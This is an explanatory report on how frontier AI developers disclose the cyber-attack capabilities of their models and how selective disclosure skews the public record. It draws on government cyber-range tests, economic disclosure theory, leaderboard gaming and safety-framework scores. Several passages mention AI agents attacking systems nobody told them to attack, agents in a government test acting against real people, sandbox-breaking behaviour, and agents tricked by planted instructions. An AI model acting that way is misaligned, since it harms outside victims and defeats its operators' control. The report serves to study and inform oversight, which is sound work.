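# Transparency of Frontier AI Developers and the Visibility of Cyber-Capable AI

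## What cyber-capable AI is and how the public learns of it

A cyber-capable AI model is one that can do substantial parts of a cyberattack, such as finding flaws in software, writing exploits or moving through a computer network. An exploit is code, or a sequence of steps, that uses a software flaw to make a system do something its owner did not permit. Most of these models are general-purpose language models, the same ones people use to write programs and answer questions. They become useful for attacks when they run as agents, which means that software around the model lets it issue commands, read the results and choose the next command, for hours if necessary. Defenders use the same skill to find flaws and fix them.

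Most public knowledge of these abilities comes from frontier developers (companies that build models at or near the highest level of capability) and a few outside testers they give access to. Much of this reporting is voluntary. Transparency here means people outside a company can find out what its models can do and what anyone has done with them.

### One attack, from first access to stolen data

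*The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report on AI as an attacker by the consultancy Booz Allen, divides an intrusion into seven stages. In a hypothetical theft of valuable designs from an engineering firm's research department, the attacker first examines the firm from outside to learn which of its machines answer on the internet and what software they run. The attacker then exploits a flaw in one machine to get in, and sets up access that will survive a restart. Next, the attacker searches the machine for passwords and other credentials, uses them to gain administrator privileges, and moves from machine to machine until one leads to the research department. Finally, the attacker copies the designs and sends them out.

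Much of the difficulty of a cyberattack comes from linking its stages, because each one depends on what the last one turned up. For years, models could help a person with the occasional stage. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, wrote in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* in April 2026 that two years earlier the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks. Claude Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks, work that takes human professionals days.

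### Capability and activity

That finding concerns capability, meaning what a model can do when given the task, the tools and enough computing time. It does not measure activity, which is what people or models actually do. A model that could rob the engineering firm may never do so, and an attacker with a mediocre model may do great harm to a firm that neglects its updates. According to AISI, quoted in the journalist Vishal Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, a real attacker must still get past the model's safeguards and the company's monitoring, find a way into the network, and avoid or outpace any security team that is watching.

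AI agents usually act on a person's instructions, but in 2026 they also attacked outside systems that nobody had told them to attack. Three US agencies named such events "control incidents" in October 2026. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the term covers significant uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise its operator's controls. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a system is the target of an ordinary cybersecurity incident. If an outsider tricked the agent with planted instructions, the agencies treat the action as instructed. The distinction affects who holds the evidence, because an organisation running a test has the full transcript when an agent breaks out of it, while a criminal directing an agent may have the only transcript.

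### From a model to a published case

Capability and activity reach the public through a chain of steps, and control passes from hand to hand along it.

| Step | Who controls it | How the chain can break |
|---|---|---|
| A developer builds a model | The developer | Nobody outside learns that the model exists |
| Someone tests its cyber capability | The developer and the testers it admits; anyone, if the weights are public | The test is too easy, too short or never happens |
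| The tester reports the result | The developer or the testing body | The result stays private |
| Someone uses the model in an attack | The attacker, or the operator of an agent that goes astray | – |
| A provider logs the use | The company whose servers run the model | The attacker runs the model on private hardware |
| Someone notices the attack | The victim, its security firm or the provider | A quiet theft leaves nothing that anyone checks |
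| Someone recognises that AI took part | Investigators or the provider | The traces look like a human's work |
| Someone publishes the case | The victim, the provider or a government | Embarrassment, legal risk or secrecy |

The public's knowledge of a model's cyber capabilities can depend heavily on one company, as it did with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, which it had not yet released. It had run the decisive tests over the preceding few days and reached its conclusion the night before. It later confirmed the rating in the system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. According to the card, a "critical" model can, given suitable tools and access, find previously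 unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and develop its own exploits for them, without a human directing each step. Outside testers have since added their own findings, but in early August the public knew of this capability because OpenAI chose to write about it.

Some attacks are hard to hide. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. The department was presumably the Department for Work and Pensions, some of whose online services were down for days after an AI-powered hack, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A department has to explain an outage like that. The engineering firm in the example only has its designs copied, so it may never notice the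 attack, and if it does, it has little reason to tell anyone.

### Who takes part

The leading US developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, mainly sell access to closed-weight models. A model's weights are the parameters that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model. The weights of a closed-weight model stay on the servers of the developer or a licensed host, so the company can log what users do, block requests, ban accounts and withdraw the model. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Z.ai mostly publish their models' weights, which anyone can download, run and change. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, lists several benefits of open weights, including that users keep their data private, no provider can change the model they are using, and researchers can study its internal workings. But publishing the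 weights also permanently removes the developer's control, because users can strip out safeguards and run copies on private systems that can't be monitored.

Anyone can test what an open-weight model can do, but no provider logs its use when it runs on private hardware. The company behind a closed-weight model can see how it is used, but outsiders learn about its capability on the company's terms. AISI estimates that the best open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed-weight ones in cyber capability.

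State programmes publish the least. Booz Allen mentions suspected Chinese actors who, by mid-August 2026, had reportedly used autonomous AI capabilities against several government organisations in one Asian country. Public statements about such programmes are rarely much firmer than this, and in the same report Booz Allen also urges the United States to speed up its own AI offence.

Two government bodies do much of the public testing. AISI, founded in 2023, is a research organisation within the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. By December 2025, when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it had studied more than 30 frontier systems, some before launch. It works with Anthropic and OpenAI through voluntary arrangements and publishes many of its results, but withholds the details of its most dangerous tasks.

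The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. The government renamed it in the autumn of 2026, and its page is now NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Its job is to make voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks, and assess the systems of both US companies and foreign adversaries. It published an assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and, with AISI, one of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, but the reports then stopped. An Associated Press story of November 8, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), reported that the centre had no permanent head and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. Two former officials told the AP that officials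 at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. For now, published government tests of American models come largely from Britain.

That dependence has already caused a problem. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after AI agents in one of its own tests acted against real people, and resumed most of its work only around October 1.

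Some private security firms test models, and others investigate break-ins for the victims. Between these two stages, attackers control how models are used in break-ins, and they have strong reason to leave no record of the use that everyone else is trying to see.

### Three ways to measure capability

The simplest measure is success on narrow tasks. AISI uses "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a small, self-contained system to retrieve a hidden string of text. It sorts them into four levels: technically minded beginner, apprentice, practitioner, and expert with ten or more years of experience. The score is the share of attempts that succeed. Before April 2025, no model could complete an expert-level task. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the general public, succeeded 73% of the time at that level.

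A high score on such tasks can hide an uneven set of skills. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security firm Irregular reported that the model averaged 100% on the firm's individual challenges in simulated network attack and in finding and exploiting flaws. On evasion, the skill of avoiding detection, it scored 52%, against 51% for its predecessor. Evasion determines whether a victim notices an attack, so progress in the other skills need not make attacks harder to detect.

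Narrow tasks also don't test whether a model can carry out a whole attack in sequence, so AISI built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to do this. The best known is "The Last Ones", a corporate network of about 20 machines in four segments. AISI divided the attack into 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover, and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. A model gets up to 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words that it reads or writes) per attempt, and AISI counts the average number of steps it completes. In April 2026 Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and became the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. The runner-up, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The range is easier than most real targets because AISI planted its weaknesses, nobody defends it, and setting off alarms has no consequences.

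By December the range had a much harder successor. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security controls and no planted attack route. AISI spent five months building it and, according to Engadget, had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

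In that test, AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no human team was responding, and a misconfigured router let the models reach internal services sooner than the designers intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, but thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. AISI considers the result a lower bound.

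The third measure, the time horizon, puts models from different years on one scale. AISI estimates how long a human expert would need for each narrow task, using timed trials for over a third of the tasks and expert estimates for the rest. It then fits a curve for each model that gives the chance of success at each task length. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives an 80% chance of success. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was 16 minutes, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task.

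The horizons of the best models grow roughly exponentially, so their pace can be summarized by a doubling time. A horizon that doubles every T months grows by a factor of 2^(12/T) in a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI estimated T at 8 months in November 2025, a little under threefold growth per year, and revised it to 4.7 months in February 2026, or nearly sixfold. The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm that tested with ten security professionals, estimated 5.7 months for the period since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

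Two models tested in April 2026, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, performed well above AISI's trend. It is hard to establish how far above, because only six tasks in the suite would take an expert eight hours or more, the longest takes twelve, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which has its latest time-horizon figures, from mid-2026, compares budgets of 2.5 million and 50 million tokens per task. The larger budget raises the horizon of the best models from roughly 2 hours to 14, which is longer than the longest task in the suite. It also makes the trend for models of the past year about 60% steeper, which shortens the doubling time by more than a third. The 4.7-month doubling time therefore depends partly on the budget AISI had fixed, and is probably too long. The mid-2026 figures predate the Astra models, and AISI saw no sign of a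 slowdown when it published the Zero Energy result in December.

All three measures cover only models that were given to testers or released publicly, and none of them records attacks. To judge how representative the public evidence is, one would need to know whether the models outsiders have never examined are much stronger than the ones they have, and whether publicly known attacks resemble the rest.

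## How selective disclosure distorts the public record

Frontier developers know far more about their models than they publish, and they mostly choose what to publish. Economists have a theory of what happens when a seller knows something that buyers don't and can decide whether to reveal it. In the simplest version, the seller's decision hardly matters, because buyers can work out what a silent seller is hiding. Economists have since explained why buyers often can't do this, and most of the reasons apply to AI developers.

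### Why silence should give a seller away

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a monopolist who sells closed boxes that each hold between 0 and 100 apples. Buyers can't see inside, but they know the seller has counted the apples. The seller may print the exact number on the box, print something vaguer such as "at least three apples", or print nothing, but may not lie.

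Suppose buyers at first assume that an unlabelled box holds the average number of apples, 50, and pay for that many. A seller with more than 50 earns more by labelling the box. Unlabelled boxes then hold at most 50 apples and 25 on average, so buyers pay for only 25. Sellers with more than 25 then label their boxes too. The average drops to 12.5, then to about 6, until only the seller of an empty box has nothing to gain from a label. Economists call this unravelling. Vague labels unravel too. Buyers take "at least six apples" to mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven.

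Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reaches the same result with a salesman who can conceal any of several pieces of data about a product but can't misreport them. The buyer shows what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism" and assumes that the salesman withholds only very unfavourable facts. The salesman then can't do better than to disclose everything. If AI developers faced such buyers, a law against lying would make a law that compels disclosure unnecessary.

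For the result to hold, disclosure must cost nothing, buyers must know that the seller has the information, and they must agree on which facts are good news. They must also be able to check what the seller says. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can check on a scale, with a doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world", which is too vague to check. Milgrom's buyer must even be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." Readers of a system card cannot verify that the developer has done this. Outside testers might do it for them, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that none of the 12 developers it scored commits to letting outsiders write their reports free of suppression. The developers' scores for transparency about test results ranged from 0% to 77%.

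### Cost, doubt and trust

In 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia worked out what happens when disclosure has a cost. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, restate the idea compactly. Let x be the value of a firm, c the cost of disclosing it, and P the price that investors pay for a firm that says nothing. The firm discloses only if x − c is at least P. Investors understand this, so P has to equal the average value of the firms that stay silent:

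P = E(x | x < P + c)

In the apple example, suppose that a box is equally likely to hold any number of apples from 0 to 100 and that a label costs as much as 10 apples. The equation then gives P = 10. A seller with fewer than 20 apples leaves the box unlabeled, and the unlabeled boxes hold 10 apples on average. Buyers pay the right price on average, but they can't tell an unlabeled box with 2 apples from one with 18.

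Disclosure can harm a developer because of what competitors, regulators or customers do with the information. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists security and trade secrets among the interests that people often set against transparency, because disclosure may reveal vulnerabilities or give away a competitive advantage. For example, a developer that explains exactly how its model broke into a system helps customers judge the model but may also help attackers copy the method. The report also points out that companies already produce much of the relevant information for their own use, so the expense of collecting it is a weak excuse for withholding it.

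Bertomeu and colleagues show that full disclosure can survive a cost if disasters are common enough, although textbooks often say that costs produce silence. Investors then value a silent firm so poorly that even a firm with bad news will bear the cost of showing that its news is no worse. Bertomeu and colleagues also let the cost vary between firms, with each firm's cost known only to itself. This helps to explain why managers' earnings forecasts contain many negative surprises, which a single fixed cost would rule out. A developer may likewise publish an unflattering result because the cost of disclosing that one happened to be low, so its publication is weak evidence that the developer publishes all such results.

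Verrecchia's sellers withhold information to save money. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) asks why managers also withhold facts whose release would not change their firm's future earnings. One answer is that investors may not know whether a manager has anything to disclose, so a manager with bad news can pretend to have no news.

Suppose one apple seller in ten never counted and can't prove it. An uncounted box holds 50 apples on average, which pulls up the value of all unlabelled boxes and gives cover to sellers who counted and disliked the answer. If q is the share of sellers who never counted, informed sellers stay silent below a threshold t that solves

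q(50 − t) = (1 − q)t²/200

When q is one in ten, t is about 24, so a small share of uninformed sellers protects nearly a quarter of the informed ones. If half the sellers are uninformed, t rises to about 41.

In 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published information about the model's safety tests, according to Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*. In the meantime, outsiders couldn't tell whether Google had skipped the tests or had run them and found dangerous capabilities. OpenAI published no system card at all for GPT-4.1. Such uncertainty can also reward companies for not testing, since a developer that never runs a test can truthfully report that it has no alarming results.

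Bertomeu and colleagues treat Verrecchia's and Dye's problems as special cases of one theory, in which the cost of disclosure is random and only the seller knows it. In Verrecchia's case the cost is fixed, and in Dye's it is either zero or infinite. The general theory fits the position of an outside reader who sees that an AI developer has published nothing about a model's cyber skills, but can't tell whether the reason is a trade secret, a security worry, legal advice or a lack of testing.

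Unravelling also needs sceptical readers, and people are less sceptical than the theory requires. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran laboratory experiments with a simple game in which a sender could disclose private information to a receiver or withhold it. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers were not sceptical enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. How much senders withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act. Those expectations were correct on average, so withholding was not a mistake.

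If apple buyers keep paying for 50 apples whenever a box has no label, every seller with fewer than 50 leaves the box unlabeled, and the buyers of those boxes pay for 25 more apples than they get, on average. They discover the shortfall when they open the box, but people who read about AI models seldom find out what a developer left out.

### Choosing which results to show

A developer usually has hundreds of test results and can choose which to publish. Milgrom shows that if a salesman has N facts and the buyer can take in only k of them, the salesman reports the k most favourable. A rational buyer then assumes that each unreported fact is no better than the worst reported one. This correction works because the buyer knows there are N facts, but someone reading a benchmark score usually doesn't know how many other scores the developer had to choose from.

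Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote on competing models' answers, is a documented case of selective disclosure. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the site let a small group of preferred companies test several models privately and publish only the score of the version they liked best. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most. In simulations, testing 10 variants raised the best score by about 100 points.

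When a company publishes only its best score, part of the gain is luck. Every score contains some chance variation, so a company can gain even by submitting the same model several times and keeping the highest score. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 10 is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 27 is about 2 above. Meta tested 27 variants of Llama 4 before one release, according to *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026).

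Partial disclosure can still help people avoid bad AI systems. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) gave people a series of tasks to do themselves or delegate to one of ten AI systems, some of them bad. Some groups saw each system's accuracy but not the quality of its data, which determined how well it would generalise. This was enough for them to avoid most of the bad systems, and the improvement offset a doubling in the number of bad ones. The benefit shrank when bad systems made up most of the pool.

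In that experiment, however, the researchers decided which fact to reveal and revealed the same one for every system. Erlei and colleagues point out that suppliers who choose for themselves can stress favourable benchmarks and under-report safety risks. They cite similar behaviour in food labelling, where makers of healthier products tend to disclose voluntarily and makers of less healthy ones often don't.

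### An advertisement and a liability

The argument for unravelling assumes that audiences treat a developer's silence as the worst possible news, which requires them to agree on what the worst news would be. Buyers of apples agree because they all prefer more to fewer, but cyber capability has no such agreed order, so the argument lacks its premise. A bank's security team may pay more for a model that finds flaws in the bank's software, while a regulator may see the same skill as a reason to hold the model back. If the developer discloses nothing, the bank may suspect that the model is weak and the regulator that it is dangerous.

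Whether the public record exaggerates or understates AI's cyber capability depends on who is disclosing and what they stand to gain. A company that is raising money or selling security services gains from an impressive demonstration, and may describe the best run and leave out the failures. A company that expects a danger rating to delay its launch gains from tests too easy to reveal much. Its fear of government intervention is reasonable, since a US order restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026. A state that plans to use its models for espionage has reason to publish nothing, although one that hopes to deter a rival might hint at more capability than it has.

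Both biases can appear in the same document. A developer might exaggerate what its model can do with the safeguards off, to impress customers, and play down how easily a determined user can bypass those safeguards.

Bias can also arise without anyone hiding anything. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic research on AI, notes that testing frontier models is expensive and that independent groups whose grants don't cover access may end up testing older models through free services. These groups can report their results honestly and still understate what current models do. The audit recommends that researchers state the exact model version, the level of capability their claims are about, and whether the model used its reasoning mode. This would take about two sentences in most papers.

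Criminals have their own reasons to exaggerate what their AI tools can do. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, an essay on what defenders can learn about attackers' use of AI, notes that sellers on underground forums often push low-quality tools for a quick profit. Numerous advertisements for AI hacking tools on these forums are therefore good evidence of demand, but not that the tools work.

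### The charge that capability announcements are marketing

According to the essay on visibility, after Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found hundreds of vulnerabilities in well-defended software, observers argued over the company's motives, how much the vulnerabilities mattered, and whether smaller models could have found them.

Suspicion is understandable when a company warns about its own model, because the company is also telling customers and investors how powerful the model is. If it withholds the model from the public, few outsiders can check its claims. The company chooses which examples to publish, and it can leave out how many attempts failed, how much its own experts helped and how many of the flaws an attacker could have used. A frightening announcement may also encourage rules that a rich company can meet more easily than its smaller competitors.

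But a motive to advertise does not make a claim false. A seller labels a box of 90 apples to get a better price, and the box still contains 90 apples. Unravelling relies on this motive, because it begins with sellers who have good news and want everyone to know. The value of a claim as evidence depends on whether someone else can check it. The maintainers of a program can examine a reported flaw and confirm that it exists, but nobody can do the same for the statement that a model is too dangerous to release, which is more like the ulcer doctor's boast.

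Outside tests have also supported some of the announcements. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish AISI's "The Last Ones" network, and GPT-6 Astra solved the harder Zero Energy network within months of OpenAI's warning about the model. Neither network had human defenders, but Astra's result makes it unlikely that OpenAI's warning was unfounded.

Warnings can also harm the companies that issue them by inviting regulation, frightening some customers and giving lawyers statements to quote after an accident. This risk makes the warnings only somewhat more credible, because a company may decide that the publicity is worth it.

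If smaller, cheaper models could have found the same flaws, Anthropic had less of a lead than its announcement suggested, as critics of its marketing argue. But many more people would then already be able to find such flaws, and the danger would be greater than Anthropic said. The marketing objection is strongest against claims that one company's model is far ahead of the rest. It is much weaker against a claim that a model found a particular flaw, once someone independent has confirmed the finding.

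### Ten developers, five visible cases

An invented example shows how much the habits of developers can shape the record. Suppose that ten developers each have a model with dangerous cyber capability. Five of them are forthcoming and disclose such a model with probability 0.9. The other five are secretive and disclose with probability 0.1. The expected number of visible cases is

5 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.1 = 4.5 + 0.5 = 5

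Half the dangerous models are therefore visible, and 90% of the visible ones come from the forthcoming developers, who have only half of the total. A reader who took the record at face value would conclude that the forthcoming developers were nine times as likely to build a dangerous model. The chance that all five secretive developers stay silent, leaving none of their dangerous models on the record, is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

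If we add ten developers with no dangerous model and so nothing to disclose, again five forthcoming and five secretive, the chance that any given developer has a dangerous model starts at 50%. If a forthcoming developer stays silent, the chance falls to 0.5/5.5, or about 9%. If a secretive one stays silent, it only falls to 4.5/9.5, or about 47%. Silence is therefore little reassurance unless the developer usually discloses its dangerous models.

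If a statistician knew the disclosure probabilities, they could correct the count by dividing each group's visible cases by its probability, which gives 4.5/0.9 + 0.5/0.1 = 10. Nobody knows these probabilities for real developers. The method also fails for a developer whose probability is zero, because there are no visible cases to scale up.

The probabilities of disclosure can also change. If critics, regulators or competitors punish the candid companies until they disclose as rarely as the secretive ones, the expected number of visible cases falls from five to one, even though all ten dangerous models still exist.

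### How published cases can fall while attacks rise

In a second invented example, some attackers use a provider's hosted models and others run open-weight models on their own hardware. Providers detect 20% of the attacks that use hosted models and publicly report 5% of those they detect. They therefore report 1% of the attacks that use hosted models and none of those that use open-weight models on the attackers' own hardware.

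| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| All attacks that use AI | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Attacks that use hosted models | 600 | 200 |
| Attacks that use self-hosted models | 400 | 1,300 |
| Hosted attacks that providers detect | 120 | 40 |
| Cases that providers publish | 6 | 2 |

Attacks rise by half from the first year to the second, but published cases fall by two-thirds because the attackers have moved elsewhere. Nobody has lied, and the providers are as vigilant and open as before.

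If h is the share of attacks that use hosted models, d the share of these that providers detect and p the share of detected cases that they publish, the total number of attacks is the number of published cases divided by h × d × p. In the first year that is 6/(0.6 × 0.2 × 0.05) = 1,000. In the second year h fell to 0.13, but a reader who assumed it was still 0.6 would calculate 2/0.006, or about 333 attacks, and wrongly conclude that AI-assisted attacks had fallen by two-thirds.

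The public record can also overstate growth in attacks. If attacks stay at the first year's level but providers double their detection rate to 40%, published cases rise from 6 to 12. Newspapers could then report that AI attacks had doubled when the only change was better monitoring.

The numbers are imaginary, but attackers do have reasons to leave hosted models. According to the essay on visibility, they will probably do so if open-weight models become about as cost-effective, if safeguards on hosted models get too restrictive, or if most attacks don't need the best models. Better safeguards could therefore reduce the number of published cases both by stopping attacks and by moving them to where developers can't see them, and the count alone would not show how much of the drop came from each. Attackers can also split an attack among several providers so that none of them sees enough to recognise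 it.

### What a selected record can support

A selectively published record is still good evidence that something is possible. One confirmed case in which a model broke into a network by itself proves that a model can do so under the conditions of that case, however many cases remain hidden and whatever the publisher's motive. It does not establish reliability, since a company that tried a thousand times can publish only the one attempt that worked.

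Confirmed cases also give a lower bound. If investigators have verified 30 separate attacks, there were at least 30. But a provider, a victim and a security firm may each describe the same attack without naming the victim, and if a reader counts it as three attacks, the total may no longer be a lower bound. Tests of capability set lower bounds too, because a tester with more time, money or skill may get more out of the same model. Anyone can study the hacking tools that are freely available, but sophisticated attackers probably have better ones, so the essay on visibility treats such tests as a lower bound at most.

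Readers can learn more by comparing sources that miss different things. Providers' logs show in detail how an attacker used a hosted model but contain nothing about self-hosted ones. Investigators of break-ins can find traces of attacks that used either kind of model, but only when a victim notices the break-in and calls them. If both report the same new technique, the technique is unlikely to be an artefact of one company's monitoring. If investigators keep finding AI-written malware while providers report a decline in misuse, attackers may have moved to models that providers can't see.

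Two overlapping lists of attacks can yield an estimate of the total if they are detailed enough to match cases. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that providers know of 40 attacks, investigators know of 50, and 10 attacks are on both lists. The investigators have found a quarter of the providers' cases. If they have also found a quarter of all attacks, the total is 200. Ecologists use the same method to estimate fish populations. The true total would be above 200 if the investigators are worse at finding attacks that use self-hosted models, as they may well be if those attackers are more careful, because they would then have found less than a quarter of all attacks. Outsiders can seldom make this estimate because they can't match the cases in one company's report with those in another's.

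Rates are much harder to obtain. Calculating the share of attacks that use AI, or the share of AI-assisted attacks that succeed, requires a count of all attacks, including the ones nobody noticed. Correcting for missed attacks with a figure from elsewhere is risky. The essay on visibility cites a US Department of Justice finding that only 15% of cybercrime is reported to law enforcement. That figure covers every kind of cybercrime, so multiplying the known AI cases by seven would assume that victims report them just as often and that investigators always recognise the AI.

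Estimating a trend in attacks from published cases requires less information than estimating their rate, because the share of attacks that becomes public need not be known as long as it stays constant. A doubling of published cases would then mean a doubling of attacks. However, that share depends on where attackers run their models, how well providers monitor use and how willing providers are to publish, all of which can change within a year. Trends in test scores are more reliable if testers keep the tasks and budget fixed, but they describe only the models that testers receive.

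Published incident counts are a weak basis for ranking developers. The developer with the most published incidents may have the most dangerous models, the most users or the most honest staff, and the count doesn't show which. Benchmark rankings rest on far more data, but they are also less reliable than they look. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* found that only three of the 394 gaps it examined between neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard were large enough to distinguish from chance, even before allowing for companies that had tested several variants and submitted the best. An outside tester can compare models fairly by giving each the same tasks and budget, but the result does not rank the companies that built them, because any of them may have a stronger unreleased model.

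## What developers publish about their models

Besides system cards for particular models, frontier developers publish safety frameworks that state which dangerous capabilities they will test for and what they will do if they find them. Researchers have scored these frameworks and companies' broader disclosure practices. The scores vary widely, but they mostly reflect whether a company has addressed a topic. Readers who want to know whether a model can break into a network have to read the cyber section of its system card.

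### Scoring companies on openness

The broadest scoring exercise is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT. It scores 13 companies on 100 indicators: 34 on the data, computing power and labour behind a model, 30 on the model itself, and 36 on its distribution and use. A company earns credit, for example, for naming the outsiders who tested the model's risks before release. Seven companies submitted reports about themselves, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six.

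The average score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) was 40.7, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, although both publish their models' weights. Outsiders can't tell from the weights alone which tests a company ran or who uses its models.

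The 17-point fall in the average score since 2024 overstates how much more secretive companies have become. The 2025 index covered four companies for the first time (DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney), and their average was 21.5. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half the fall. Five companies from the 2024 edition also dropped out, and the researchers rewrote the indicators and made several harder to satisfy. Companies also cooperated less, with 30% of those the researchers contacted agreeing to submit a report, down from 74%. In 2024, companies had responded to the request by making new information public on about 17 indicators on average.

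Some of the decline is real. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Of the nine companies scored in both years, seven lost points. Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost six or fewer, which tougher indicators could easily explain, but OpenAI lost 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Mistral's loss may partly reflect its failure to submit a report, but OpenAI and Meta did submit reports.

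The 2025 edition appears to be the latest, and the models it covers, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, are several generations old. None of its indicators specifically covers hacking, so a company could score in the nineties without publishing any cyber tests. On testing in general, Wan and colleagues found that companies usually publish evaluations of capabilities and risks, but often explain too little of the method for an outsider to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests.

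Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle of the index. They are the five companies in it that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Wan and colleagues suggest that major companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. If buyers were fully sceptical and assumed the worst about anything undisclosed, these companies would have to disclose more.

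### What safety frameworks commit companies to

A safety framework is useful to outsiders if they can later tell whether the company followed it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, scored 12 frameworks that companies published after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. Its 65 weighted criteria draw on industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They cover risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance, with each area weighted equally. A framework got 0% on a criterion it didn't mention, 25% for limited information, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% for exemplary treatment. A promise that the company "will" act scored higher than a statement that it "may consider" acting.

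Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Meta scored 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, xAI 16% and Cohere, in last place, 8%. The median was 18%. The scores are low and the standard was deliberately ambitious, but a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. Anthropic has since replaced the framework that the researchers scored.

The frameworks leave companies a lot of discretion over what they disclose. Commitments to publish test results vary widely, and the researchers found that some frameworks' commitments had weakened without a change log or a clear justification. All 12 frameworks scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept, often because they relied on words such as "severe" that nobody can measure. Meta's framework is more concrete about one outcome the company aims to prevent, the fully automated compromise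 of a corporate-scale network with up-to-date software and multi-factor authentication. A tester could build such a network and check whether a model can compromise it.

Even a precise threshold is of little use if the company can remove it. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded them on cyber tests. xAI published its final framework in August without any such thresholds. It had also released Grok 4 without a model card, despite a commitment to share evaluation results. The scoring could not fully capture this because the researchers graded what companies had written rather than what they did, so a careless company with well-written documents may score above a careful one that writes little.

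DeepSeek and Alibaba have no score because neither had joined the Seoul commitments or published a framework. Six companies that had joined, including Mistral and Zhipu AI (now called Z.ai), had still not published a framework when the research ended.

### Two recent system cards

In 2026 the cyber sections of system cards became much more important, because OpenAI and Anthropic now use them to justify releasing models that can write working exploits. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out the same day as the model, as OpenAI had promised in *Path to Astra*. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better* and Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* give further scores. For Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the main accounts are Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*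 (2026) and *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the system card.

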